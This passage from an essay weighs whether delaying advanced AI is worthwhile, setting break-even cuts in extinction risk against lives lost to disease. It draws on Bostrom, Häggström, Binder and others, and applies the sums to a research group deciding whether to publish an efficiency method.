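Delay also costs lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year without it costs 6 million lives. The delay breaks even when the two sides are equal:

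6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

On these assumptions, people should want a year's delay if they think it cuts the risk by more than that, and faster progress if they think it cuts the risk by less. The comparison comes out the same for a delay of any length, because a month's delay brings a twelfth of the benefit and a twelfth of the harm.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, does the first half of this calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), which explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is a strong case for safety research, which causes few deaths. A year's delay that cut the risk by the same amount would pass the test only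 narrowly, saving 8 million lives and losing 6 million. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk.

A delay can't remove more risk than there is. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At that level, a delay has to remove only a tiny fraction of the risk to break even, but if the danger is small, the same delay has to remove most of it.

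| Chance that AI causes extinction | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.15% |
| **10%** | 0.75% |
| **1%** | 7.5% |
| **0.1%** | 75% |

The benefit of advanced AI matters just as much. If it would prevent only a hundredth of yearly deaths, the break-even falls to 0.0075 points, and if it would prevent half of them, it rises to 0.375. Counting years of life instead of lives also lowers it. Most people who die of disease are old, and a cure might give them ten more years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The break-even is then

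(6 million × 10) ÷ (8 billion × 40) ≈ 0.019 percentage points.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), whose term "information hazard" is common in this debate, makes the opposite case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view.

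His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

The result depends on the extraordinary gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

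People can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom therefore assumes that this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates how long to wait. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the starting risk across the top.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
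| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because slow work gives little reason to wait and very fast work is soon finished. Someone who cares less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the promised centuries of life count for less to them. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% a year, a 3% yearly discount lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

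His formula for the best waiting time contains a break-even like the one above. Waiting is worthwhile if the yearly cut in risk exceeds

(1 − p) × m₀ − m₁,

where p is the current chance that a launch kills everyone, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1 in 40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1 in 1,400, or 0.07%). The factor (1 − p) appears because people who die while waiting would have gained nothing from a launch that failed. At p = 20%, delay has to cut the risk by about 1.9 points a year, some 26 times the simple break-even.

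Two assumptions explain the difference. Bostrom expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths instead of a tenth, which multiplies the break-even by about ten. He also gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year (m₀). This gives the right average lifespan but implies 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Deaths are concentrated among the old, so a short delay leads to fewer deaths than his model implies. If m₀ matched actual deaths, at a little under 0.8%, the break-even at 20% risk would be about 0.55 points.

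Bostrom's later models agree better with people who want a late slowdown. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. If that system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, his best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to finish it quickly and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would still come 3.7 years sooner than if nobody had hurried. On this view, publishing the 10% method early in development does good, but publishing it during the pause might do harm if it helped a less patient developer launch first.

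Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again, an exemption for national security might push AI into the military, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Few of these risks arise when one group keeps a method to itself, because doing so creates no regulator and no political movement. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that uses its lead to take precautions risks fewer of these problems than a government ban does, partly because the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

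Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis is too narrow. He cares about future generations, which a person-affecting view leaves out, and thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of life to the age of 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never discusses consent. People would still need the calculation to have some idea of the risks they were consenting to, but those who do the calculation would no longer make the decision.

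### Counting people who are not yet born

Future people change the answer more than any other input, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay would prevent few of them. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that each counts as much as a person alive now. Extinction would then cost about 1.008 trillion lives instead of 8 billion, and the break-even falls to

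6 million ÷ 1.008 trillion ≈ 0.0006 percentage points.

Giving each future person only a hundredth of the weight of a living one still lowers it from 0.075 to 0.033.

Bostrom himself made this argument famous. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces it to his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which held that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. He went further in a 2013 passage that Häggström quotes, valuing a cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. That implies at least 10 quadrillion lives to come, so the 6 million lives lost to a year's delay are very few by comparison.

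With future people included, the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the background danger of going without it. If h is the yearly chance of another permanent catastrophe, a year's wait improves humanity's chance of survival when it cuts the AI risk by more than

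h × (1 − p).

For example, if h is 0.02% and p is 20%, the break-even is 0.016 percentage points. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. He also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles, so giving them better safety techniques may encourage them to launch sooner.

| Who counts, and what advanced AI would do | Break-even cut in extinction risk per year of delay |
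|---|---|
| **Living people; AI prevents a tenth of deaths** | 0.075 points |
| **Living people; AI prevents all deaths** | 0.75 points |
| **Living people, in Bostrom's model at 20% risk** | 1.9 points |
| **Living people and a trillion future people; AI prevents a tenth of deaths** | 0.0006 points |
| **Humanity's survival only, with other risks of 0.02% a year** | 0.016 points |

No experiment could settle which row is right, because the rows rest partly on different views about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, people who never come to exist miss nothing, so preventing their lives harms nobody. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes the argument from future generations on different grounds. A utilitarian counts wellbeing wherever it occurs, and so need not regard a future populated by AI systems as without value, provided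 those systems could have good lives. Someone who accepts this will care much less whether humans survive or AI replaces them, and the low break-evens will no longer follow.

### Should a researcher rely on these sums?

The university group can now put its two sums together. On the first set of assumptions, a year's delay saves a net 74 million lives, and publication brings the critical threshold forward by 3.2 days on average. Publishing therefore costs

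74 million × 0.0087 years ≈ 640,000 expected lives,

compared with 300 from ordinary misuse. Those 300 deaths are worth about two minutes of faster progress. Even with a catastrophe term of 750, misuse makes almost no difference to the total.

Suppose instead that a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. The delay then saves 4 million lives and loses 6 million, so publishing the method saves about 17,000. Changing this one input, which nobody can measure, turns the group's estimate from a disaster into a large benefit. In both cases, acceleration has a much larger effect than misuse.

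Delay could also raise the risk for other reasons, since a slower field might leave an overhang or hand the lead to a careless developer. If delay is as likely to raise the risk by one point as to lower it by one, the two effects cancel and only the 6 million lives lost to disease remain, which favours publishing. At 60% confidence that delay helps, each year of delay saves a net 10 million lives, and publishing the method loses about 87,000. The break-even point is about 54%, so the group's answer depends on whether its initial confidence was slightly above or below that.

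Averages over such guesses are a poor guide to a single paper. The same calculation would apply to an engineer who saves the whole field one minute by fixing a bug in popular training software. Under the first set of assumptions, the fix would cause about 140 deaths, and under the second it would prevent about four. Nearly all work in AI could be judged this way, and the result could reverse whenever somebody revised a guess.

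The effects of speed are still real, and a group that ignores them is implicitly valuing them at zero, which is also a guess. But these calculations are more useful for setting a rule that covers everyone, where thousands of results are at stake and officials can revise the limit as evidence improves. They also help identify which evidence to look for. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs together.

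If five groups find the same method and each decides alone whether to publish, the group with the most optimistic estimate will tend to publish first, however carefully the other four made theirs. A group whose estimate slightly favours publishing should therefore ask others who know about the method for their estimates before acting on its own.

The misuse estimate deserves more trust, although its range is also wide. Everyone agrees that helping an attacker is bad, and experts can examine the parts of the estimate separately. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's work and supplied their own estimates. Their median for the more dangerous scenario was 8,000 expected deaths a year, compared with his 14,000. For the present, both estimates were 2,000. No comparable group has agreed on how a year's delay affects the risk of extinction.

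Expected deaths are most useful as a measure when two versions of a paper differ in only one hazard. Suppose the group can describe the 10% saving for large models and leave out the settings that help a few people build a specialised model. Laboratories gain the same 10% from either version, so acceleration doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its size or sign. The shorter version then prevents most of the 300 expected deaths, or most of the 1,050 if a catastrophe is included. Its only drawback is that honest researchers lose settings they wanted.
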